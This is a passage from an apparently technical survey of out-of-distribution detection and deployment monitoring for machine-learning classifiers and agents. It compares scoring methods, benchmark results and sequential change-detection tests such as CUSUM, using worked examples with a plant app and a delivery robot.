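|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| **Energy score** | 0.69 | 1.13 | 10.0 |
| **Standard deviations from the nearest class** | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| **Density of the training data** | 0.11 | 0.40 | $2 \times 10^{-71}$ |

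Distance and density both detect the input at 10, but not a fox whose learned feature happens to be 1. The network has placed the fox at the centre of the dog class, so any score that depends only on $x$ will be the same for the fox as for a typical dog.

Distance scores also take more computing time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, timed many detectors on batches of 200 pictures and found that some, including the nearest-neighbour score, took orders of magnitude longer than the simplest ones. Memory can be a problem too. For a network with 2,048 features and 1.2 million training pictures, storing every feature list takes about 10 gigabytes, while storing the averages and covariance for 1,000 classes takes about 25 megabytes.

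### Limiting the open space

The one-dimensional classifier labels everything to the right of zero as a dog, however far away it is. Researchers in *open set recognition*, which studies classifiers that may encounter unknown classes, call the region far from the training data *open space*. They try to limit how much of this region a classifier assigns to its known labels.

Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier definition of the resulting *open-space risk*. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts an input and 0 if it rejects it, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of ordinary and foreign inputs. Then

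$$R(f) = \frac{\int f(x)\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\, dx}{\int f(x)\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\, dx + \int f(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)\, dx}.$$

A detector that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and 30% of foreign ones has a risk of $0.30 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.24$. The detector could reduce this risk to nearly zero by accepting only the few most typical inputs, so engineers also have to track how many ordinary inputs it rejects.

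Some open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes by restricting where a known label can apply. In the example, accepting only inputs within three standard deviations of a class would confine the known labels to the range from −2.5 to 2.5. This rule would reject the input at 10 but accept the fox at 1. A boundary in a deep network's feature space therefore does not protect against objects from unknown classes that the network maps inside it.

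### Modelling the inputs and training on outliers

The fox might still be detectable in the original picture. A *generative model* learns the distribution of the pictures themselves, and its log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ can serve as a score. This requires training and running a second model, often larger than the classifier, but the second model doesn't have to discard the details the classifier ignores.

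*Outlier exposure* changes the classifier instead. Engineers collect a set of foreign examples and train the network to be maximally uncertain about them. As Li and colleagues write it, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $f$ is now the classifier, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the outliers. With ten classes, the network learns to report 10% for each when it sees an outlier, so its maximum softmax probability is low. Running the detector costs no more than before, but someone has to choose the outliers and train the network on them.

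### Near and far inputs

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that compares detectors under common conditions, divides foreign inputs into *near* and *far*. Near inputs show new kinds of things but otherwise resemble the training data, while far inputs also differ obviously in style or setting. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the near inputs are small pictures of other objects, and the far inputs include handwritten digits and textures.

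The enlarged version by Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. The AUROCs below include its results for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ASH, a later method, simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring the input.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
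| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

No method performs best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, and it does much worse on ImageNet when the network is a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance at detecting out-of-scope inputs that resemble ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet because they could not easily find outliers that didn't overlap with the test images.

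Every method in the table detects near inputs less reliably than far ones, but on ImageNet this gap is partly a result of how Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets. ImageNet's classes were too varied for them to sort out-of-distribution images by subject, so they classed each dataset as near or far by how hard its images were to detect.

The standard test also leaves out familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, such as a daisy in the snow. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes as ordinary inputs, near-input AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. For maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. A deployed detector may therefore raise many of its alarms for objects the classifier was meant to recognise.

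### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. It converts a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists indicates how well the phrase fits the picture. A user can build a classifier by typing the class names, without further training. The *MCM* detector applies maximum softmax probability to these similarities.

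Typing in class names also makes it easy to add names for things that are not supposed to appear. *NegLabel* takes a large set of such negative labels from a dictionary database. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, write its score as

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\text{sim}/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\text{sim}/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{\text{sim}/\tau}},$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the picture and a label and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. Suppose an aeroplane gets exponentiated similarities of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 12 for "aeroplane" and 4 for "bridge". A classifier with only the first two labels reports "cat" at 75%. NegLabel's score is $4/20 = 0.2$, so the picture looks foreign. The negative labels supply the "neither" option that an ordinary classifier lacks, though only for things that resemble something on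 the list.

*ClusterMine* (2025) compared several of these detectors using ImageNet as the familiar data. Its own method automatically finds suitable labels in a collection of text.

| Method | SSB (near) | NINCOv2 (near) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.797 | 0.925 | 0.904 |
| NegLabel | 0.828 | 0.931 | 0.831 |
| ClusterMine | 0.860 | 0.959 | 0.918 |

On OpenOOD's version of the test, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.967 for textures and 0.802 and 0.842 for the two near datasets. The near average of 0.822 matches the best that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023, when they combined ASH with a training method that distorts and mixes images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multi-round conversation with a language model that also accepts images, and reports improvements over earlier detectors on near and far inputs.

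Some published scores are better than they should be. A common measure is FPR95, the share of out-of-scope inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-scope ones. Yang and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 on a popular group of four datasets from 14.04% to 6.72% by learning new negative labels from suspicious pictures as they arrive. But *NegRefine* (2025) cites a manual check of two datasets in that group, Places and Textures, in which 59.5% of the sampled Places pictures and 25.6% of the Textures pictures belonged to an ImageNet class.

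If those proportions hold throughout, a detector that judged every picture by its content would accept about 57% of Places and 24% of Textures, so its average FPR95 over the four datasets would be at least 20%. A detector that scores 6.72% must therefore be rejecting many pictures of known things, perhaps because it recognises the general look of the dataset.

The rankings also depend on the application. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors with three vision-language models and 17 sets of familiar data. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one set. Changing only the vision-language model changed which detector ranked first in 7 of 13 settings.

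They traced the reversals to two kinds of evidence. *Level* is how well the best label fits in absolute terms, and *sharpness* is how much better it fits than the other labels. MCM measures only sharpness, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves its percentages unchanged. On a set of bird species, where level separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, MCM's FPR95 was 23%, compared with 2% for a score that uses the highest logit. Even familiar satellite images don't match any label sharply, so MCM did little better than chance on them.

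How well negative labels work depends on the dataset. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits, although it had selected nearly the same list of words for both. *COOkeD* (2025) also found that NegLabel often did worse than MCM on kinds of images that CLIP handles poorly.

De la Jara and colleagues suggest a precaution that needs no foreign examples. For each input, they convert the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ordinary inputs, and use the lowest as the new score. A picture at the 90th, 60th and 2nd percentiles scores 2, so one strong sign of novelty is enough to produce a low score. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. They also recommend retesting the detector whenever the familiar data or the vision-language model changes.

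### The argument that these scores answer a different question

Li and colleagues think better scoring formulas cannot solve the underlying problem. They object that confidence measures uncertainty about the label, and this objection applies to every score computed from a model's outputs. Distance scores show only whether an input produces unusual features. The researchers ran several experiments to measure how much error this causes.

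In the first, Li and colleagues collected features from four ImageNet-trained networks for both ordinary and foreign pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They call it an oracle because it learns from examples of the foreign pictures, which a real detector would not have. Even so, it could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder datasets. They describe its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find a boundary that a linear one cannot, but a detector with no foreign examples has a much harder task.

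A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows how the information is lost. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't take any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training didn't require the network to learn one.

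Even if the features contain the difference, a distance score may fail to detect it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined dimensions, choosing the number that worked best for each set of foreign pictures. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average.

Irrelevant dimensions can make a distance score much worse at detecting foreign inputs. Suppose a foreign input differs from ordinary ones by five standard deviations in one dimension and is otherwise typical. A score that uses only that dimension has an AUROC above 0.999. With 2,048 independent dimensions, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. The foreign input's average is only 25 higher, so the AUROC falls to about 0.61.

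The best dimensions also depend on what the foreign inputs are. When Li and colleagues chose dimensions to detect one dataset, detection of the others got worse. A designer who doesn't know which foreign inputs will appear cannot choose the best dimensions in advance.

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs can flag familiar inputs and miss foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is reasonably uncertain which label to give even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when detectors had to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. The networks also labelled pictures of striped textures as confidently as ordinary photographs, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, the average FPR95 of maximum softmax probability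 was 66.5%.

### Ensembles, scale and outliers

An *ensemble* of several networks might seem to solve this, because the members could disagree about unfamiliar inputs. If $p$ is one member's prediction, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and the expectation averages over members, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\mathbb{E}[p]) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I.$$

The first part is the members' average uncertainty, and $I$ is their disagreement. In the one-dimensional example, classifiers with slopes of 1.8, 2 and 2.2 all assign "dog" a probability above 99.99999% when $x = 10$, so the ensemble gives no warning.

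Li and colleagues object more generally that an ensemble's members converge on the same parameters as the training set grows, so their disagreement vanishes even though foreign inputs can still occur. In an experiment that modelled uncertainty in only the last layer, detection did get worse with more training data. However, large networks can remain different even after training on a lot of data. For example, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers varied much more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. Ensembles may therefore detect some unfamiliar conditions in practice, but their members may not disagree about a particular foreign object.

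Larger networks trained on more data learn more features and detect foreign inputs better. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability was 77% for a standard network and 56% for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the oracle classifier had an error of more than 5%, and the best real detector did considerably worse. Some gains from scale may come from familiarity with the test data, since detection improved sharply for models trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

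When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, it helped with most new classes but not with handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of the familiar classes, apparently because it trained the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues also found that outlier training helped mainly when the test pictures resembled the outliers.

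Adding an explicit "anything else" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Why a likelihood is not enough

A generative model doesn't depend on the classifier's features, but Li and colleagues argue that it answers yet another question. Its likelihood describes how common an input is among ordinary inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign are

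$$\frac{P(\text{foreign} \mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{ordinary})}.$$

The best score for detecting foreign inputs is the ratio of an input's likelihood under the foreign distribution to its likelihood under the ordinary one, and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator. Suppose ordinary inputs are centred at 0 and foreign ones at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and +2 the same likelihood, although +2 is far more likely to be foreign, and its AUROC is 0.86. An inaccurate model centred far to the left would give lower likelihoods to inputs further to the right, and its AUROC would be 0.92, the highest possible. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real features, where making a model of ImageNet less accurate steadily improved its detection of foreign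 pictures.

Likelihood also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect inputs that are neither cats nor dogs.

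One remedy is to check whether an input is *typical*, meaning that it lies where most samples lie. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly every sample is about 100 units away from it. A test based on distance from the origin would therefore flag an input at the origin, but a test based on the average of the input's coordinates would not, because that average is close to zero for ordinary samples too. The best property to test again depends on the foreign inputs.

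Scores from modern image generators can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues used the error of a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, as a score. The model, trained on ImageNet, detected pictures of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures that it had never trained on.

### What the scores can still detect

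The critique shows that the scores cannot be relied on to detect every kind of foreign input, but they can still be useful. A smoke alarm detects particles rather than fire, and it works because the two usually occur together. Several of the detectors above have AUROCs over 0.95 on far inputs, so they can catch many gross mistakes, such as a photo of a skin rash sent to a plant app. However, this success gives an operator only weak evidence about how well they detect near inputs.

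The warning would be valuable for medical signals. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested classifiers of electrical recordings from the brain and found that their accuracy fell almost to chance on foreign data. A generative detector was good at catching these foreign recordings but poor at predicting which ordinary recordings the classifier would get wrong. Maximum softmax probability was good at predicting those errors but poor at catching foreign recordings, so the study proposes using both. The generative detector worked on brain recordings even though such detectors have failed on photographs, so engineers have to test each method on their own kind of data.

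Li and colleagues recommend extensive pre-training as an aid, along with methods that try to estimate the probability that an input is foreign. Such an estimate requires some assumption about what foreign inputs look like. Li and colleagues acknowledge that representative examples are often unavailable, as in self-driving, where each surprise is different. Distance scores don't require a description of foreign inputs, but they work only if those inputs produce unusual features.

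Guérin and colleagues proposed another response, which is to change the goal to predicting when the model will fail. One of Li and colleagues' own tests shows why this is appealing. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. Detection based on the output scores accepted at least 95% of these pairs, which counts as a failure to detect a new source. But the task and the possible answers were the same, so the model could have answered many of the pairs correctly, and an operator would have little reason to reject those.

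The failure-based goal also covers errors on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that has not properly learned a traffic sign within its domain. If a system gets 90 of 900 ordinary inputs wrong and also receives 100 objects from unknown classes, a perfect novelty detector would prevent only 100 of the 190 errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore argues for evaluating the two kinds of error together.

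Existing novelty detectors may not be the best tools for this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at predicting failures. The new goal also doesn't recover information that the network has discarded. If a network gives dogs the same features as cats, a failure predictor that uses those features will rate the label "cat" as reliable for both. A failure predictor would reduce the false alarms about snowy daisies, but it would still miss the fox at $x = 1$.

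A single score also doesn't identify the kind of problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that very different shifts can all produce extreme values of the same score. A dirty lens and an unknown animal might score the same, though the lens needs cleaning and the animal needs a person to identify it. Evidence gathered over time can sometimes distinguish them, since a dirty lens affects every frame.

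All these results assume that nobody is trying to deceive the detector. An attacker can alter an out-of-scope input until the network assigns it familiar features or high confidence, even if it still looks wrong to a person. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that such attacks easily defeat existing detectors, and that adding a detector gives an attacker one more component to target. A high familiarity score is therefore poor evidence that an input is safe if its source has a reason to fool the system.

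## Noticing that the surroundings have changed

A detector that scores one input at a time can't detect a robot's worn motor, because every frame from the robot's camera still shows an ordinary corridor. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* describes a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until its learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds less obvious causes, such as a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

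The mix of inputs can drift too. In autumn, the plant app may receive more photographs of berries and fewer of daisies, though each photograph resembles those in its training data. In both cases, the evidence is in the sequence of observations.

### Predicting the next observation

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, defined the agent's version of this problem as detecting when the dynamics of a process differ from those in training. Their detector monitors prediction errors, as many later ones do. Engineers record ordinary runs and train a model $f$ to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. In use, the monitor computes

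$$e_t = o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t)$$

and compares these errors with their normal range, which engineers should measure on runs that the model did not train on.

Suppose the delivery robot makes moves of 50 cm, and on a dry floor its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 cm. On a wet floor it slips and stops 1.26 cm short on average, which is 0.63 standard deviations. It also stops at least that short on 26% of dry moves, so one such move is weak evidence that the floor is wet. An average shortfall of 1.26 cm over 35 moves would be strong evidence, because a shortfall at least that large would occur on a dry floor only about once in 10,000 sets of 35 moves.

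But the engineer doesn't know when the floor will get wet, so they have to keep checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 separate batches of dry moves, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that tests designed for a single use have highly inflated false-alarm rates when run continuously.

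### A test that can run continuously

Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the errors under normal conditions and $p_1$ their distribution after the suspected change. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies in a likelihood ratio after every move:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_1(e_i)}{p_0(e_i)}.$$

If nothing has changed, each factor averages $\int p_0(e)\,\frac{p_1(e)}{p_0(e)}\,de = 1$, whatever happened before. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. If he stops as soon as he has £1,000, his average winnings still can't lift him above £1, so his chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. In general,

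$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

The bound holds however long the test runs and however often the engineer checks it. The same ratio underlies the sequential probability ratio test, which *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) credits to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's test also has a lower boundary, at which the engineer accepts that nothing has changed.

The delay is easier to calculate with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the robot's errors are normally distributed, a move that falls $z$ standard deviations short adds $0.63z - 0.2$ to the sum. The average addition is −0.2 on a dry floor and +0.2 on a wet one. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the sum has to reach $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, so the alarm comes after about $6.9/0.2 \approx 35$ moves on the wet floor, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 moves. Making the false-alarm limit ten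 times stricter adds only about 12 moves, but a slip half as large would take about 140 moves to detect, even with a test designed for it.

The robot travels about 17 metres in 35 moves, braking as if the floor were dry, and it may slide into somebody at a corner. If it tracks its position by counting wheel turns, its estimate is off by 44 cm by the time the alarm sounds, enough to miss a doorway or drive off the edge of a ramp. A robot that keeps learning may also add the slipping moves to its model of normal movement. Sequential tests are therefore better suited to catching harm that builds up gradually than to preventing a single irreversible mistake.

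### Restarting the test

The calculation assumed that the test began when the floor became wet. If the robot first makes 500 dry moves, the sum falls to about −100 and needs more than 500 wet moves to recover. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(e_t)}{p_0(e_t)}\right).$$

This is equivalent to starting a new test at every move and raising the alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to convert other sequential tests in the same way.

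The conversion weakens the guarantee because, with a new test starting at every move, a false alarm will eventually happen. Engineers instead use the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm. A threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 moves, or about 17 minutes at one move per second. The true average is often much higher, but guaranteeing an average of a million moves requires raising the threshold to 13.8, which doubles the detection delay to about 69 moves.

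The test also depends on the choice of $p_1$. If a faulty motor makes the robot overshoot by 1.26 cm, the score in the test for slipping falls by 0.6 per move on average, and the test will almost certainly never raise an alarm. The engineer can average two products, one for each direction, which preserves the false-alarm bound and delays the alarm by only three or four moves. But the combined test covers only the kinds of change that someone included.

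The false-alarm bound requires an accurate $p_0$, including any dependence between successive errors. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* notes that a robot's observations within one episode are correlated in time. On a single dry move, a shortfall of 1.5 standard deviations adds 0.75 to the sum. If a thick carpet causes the same shortfall ten times in a row, the sum rises by 7.5 and the robot raises a false alarm.

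### Experiments on changed dynamics

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults, introducing the fault at step 166 of a 500-step run. The table shows six of the faults. The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary scores above the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty ones. The delays use each detector's own threshold, set in advance on ordinary data.

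| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | False alarms | Its delay, in steps | Shortest delay of any detector (its AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Stuck engine | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 (0.889) |
| Every movement magnified | Transition model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 (0.899) |
| Magnification that grows slowly | Transition model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 (0.799) |
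| Delayed observations | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 | 73 (0.533) |
| Movement magnified only when the main engine fires | Transition model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 146 (0.470) |

The transition model is a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. It had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score it gave on held-out ordinary data, and most scores on faulty data stayed below that for a long time. In the last row, the run ended before it raised an alarm. The time-series detector, which summarises recent steps with statistics such as their mean and slope, had a slightly lower average AUROC of 0.839 but an average delay of 49 steps.

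A short delay can also be misleading. In the last two rows, the fastest detectors performed near or below chance, so their alarms may have had little to do with the fault. The transition model also did worse when the change was smaller, with an AUROC of only 0.608 when the fault made each movement 15% larger, compared with 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size. Mittag and colleagues used one simulator and one trained policy, and they present the rankings as a demonstration of their benchmark rather than a final judgment of the detectors.

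Other experiments confirm that the best detector depends on the fault. Aljaafari and colleagues built a detector that takes the last ten steps of each measured variable and computes the mean and how closely the latest value resembles the earlier ones. They tested it on a cart that balances a pole and on two simulated robot arms. When they added noise that persisted from step to step, a detector based on prediction errors often did little better than chance. On one arm, with noise that depended on the previous two steps, the prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for their detector. A plausible reason is that if a sensor reads 10 cm too far to the right at two steps in a row, the predicted movement between the readings is still correct.

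Severe noise in the same arm's actions reversed the ranking. The prediction-error detector scored 0.99 and the two-statistic detector 0.65. The simpler detector took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for the other, so an engineer could reasonably run both, though they would then get false alarms from each.

### Surprise in a world model

Some agents already have a *world model*, a learned simulator that they use to predict what they will observe next, often in compressed form. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use such a model to detect lasting changes without choosing a threshold by hand.

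At each step the model encodes the situation using both its history and the current image. The detector then removes one or both of these sources and measures how far the resulting prediction is from the full encoding, using the KL divergence. It reports a novelty when

$$D(\text{history only}) + D(\text{image only}) > D(\text{neither}).$$

In familiar surroundings, the history alone predicts the encoding well. If the three distances are 2, 10 and 30, there is no alarm, because the first two add up to 12, which is less than 30. If lava then appears in a doorway, the history predicts the encoding poorly, and the distances might become 22, 14 and 30. The first two now add up to 36, which is more than 30 and triggers an alarm.

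Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the new detector in small grid worlds, four Atari games and four simulated bodies, with 300 episodes in each changed environment. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% everywhere, while Danesh and Fern's detector averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the simulated bodies. If these are rates per step, 1% could still mean ten false alarms in 1,000 steps. When the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, the new detector responded almost at once. It took 46 steps to detect altered gravity in Seaquest and 53 to detect a boxer's missing arm.

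Changes in physics that barely affected the image were harder to detect. With heavier damping in the joints of a four-legged robot, the average delay was 113 steps and the AUROC was 0.507. On the pole-balancing task, Danesh and Fern's detector detected a similar change within two steps, but its false-alarm rate reached 68%.

### Harmful and harmless change

Like the scores for single inputs, these detectors react to harmless change. If the plant app names berries as accurately as daisies, its makers don't need an alarm every autumn. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes the same problem with tests on individual input variables.

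Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper bound on the error rate under the original conditions and a lower bound on the average error rate since release, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Suppose the app got 10% of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong. With 95% confidence, a standard bound puts its true error rate below 13.9%. If the makers tolerate an increase of 5 points, the alarm is raised when the lower bound on the average error rate in use exceeds 18.9%. Like the running product, the lower bound has to remain valid at all times so that the makers can check it after every photograph.

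A more harmful shift is easier to detect. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the increase in error. But an error rate averaged since release responds slowly after a long period of few errors. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 photographs and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 200 photographs to reach 15%, even if the error rate is known exactly.

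The tests also need correct answers, which are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many guesses from a second model. Suppose the error rate calculated from the guesses is 20% on the unlabelled inputs and 22% on the labelled inputs, where the true rate is 30%. The monitor adds the 8-point difference to the 20% and estimates 28%. This correction removes the bias however bad the second model is, although a better model makes the estimate more precise.

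In Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiments, each round had one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true average error passed the limit at round 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about round 760 and a monitor that used only the labels at about round 800, while one without labels raised none. In another test, a language model began receiving harder questions at round 200, and its average error passed the limit at round 280. The alarms came at about rounds 500 and 530. By the earlier alarm, about 4,800 questions had arrived since the change. Both monitors therefore allowed a long period of poor answers before raising an alarm. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a safety system, and lowering it would make the delays longer.

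### Monitoring without any labels

Without labels, a monitor can estimate errors from the inputs alone. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how many new cases exceed a threshold and raises an alarm when that number grows significantly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that the false-alarm guarantees of such methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration. If the model becomes overconfident under the new conditions, the estimated error may barely change.

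Another approach trains a second model to agree with the deployed one on old data and to disagree with it as often as possible on new data. If the old data determine the right answers to the new inputs, the second model can't disagree much without getting old cases wrong. Suppose it disagrees on 4% of fresh inputs from the old source but on 30% of the new ones. The old data evidently leave many of the new answers open, so the deployed model's answers there are partly arbitrary. This monitor can also avoid flagging a harmless shift. Daisies in snow might look very different from the training photographs and still cause little disagreement, because every model that recognises ordinary daisies recognises them too.

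*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops D3M, a disagreement-based Bayesian monitor that doesn't need the training data after release. Under certain assumptions, it provably raises few false alarms for harmless shifts and reliably detects harmful ones. Experiments on images and health data supported the approach, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs, and it needed careful tuning.

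Disagreement shows that an answer is poorly supported, but the answer may still be right. Like an ensemble, this kind of monitor misses errors that all the models share. A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a change in the right answers. If botanists rename a species, for example, the photographs stay the same but the app's old answer becomes wrong.

### Data that the agent's own actions produce

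A classifier's answers usually don't affect its next input, but an agent chooses where to go, so the data it collects depend on its policy as well as its surroundings. If the delivery robot takes a new route because one customer has moved, its camera records unfamiliar corridors, and a detector may raise an alarm even though the building hasn't changed.

Training can cause the same confusion. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe an agent that learned to walk from left to right through a door and never looked back at it. Their detector treated the back of the door as novel, although it had always been there. In a test where the real change was a disabled goal, the detector's accuracy was 49%. It rose to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides of the map.

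Scores can also drift as an ordinary task progresses, which can make a detector seem better at finding faults than it is. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared its scores after each fault with those from earlier in the same run. But it also separated late steps from early ones in runs without a fault, with an AUROC of 0.812. When they compared faulty and ordinary runs at the same time step, its AUROC fell to 0.539.

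The agent's behaviour can also hide a change. Suppose the delivery robot slips only when it reverses, which it does on one move in ten. A test that pools all moves gains 0.2 on each reverse and loses 0.2 on each of the others. That averages −0.16 per move, so the test will probably never raise an alarm. A separate test for reversing would still need about 35 reverses, or 350 moves in all. This may partly explain why the lander's fault was so hard to detect when it affected only the main engine.

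An agent may also avoid the evidence of a change. If the robot fails a few deliveries in a wet corridor and learns to go around it, its success rate recovers and a monitor for harmful change raises no alarm. The floor is still wet, and the robot will have to cross it when the other route is closed. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that even with a monitor that tracks reward directly, an agent in a high-stakes setting may be unable to recover by the time the reward falls.

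Five of the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* leave out this feedback. Mittag and colleagues added noise and similar faults to recordings of successful landings, so the lander never responded to its faulty sensors. The near-perfect score for noisy sensors comes from this kind of test. They simulated the stuck engine during flight. The best detector for that fault examined which states the lander reached, so it may have detected the fault's effect on the flight path instead of the fault itself.

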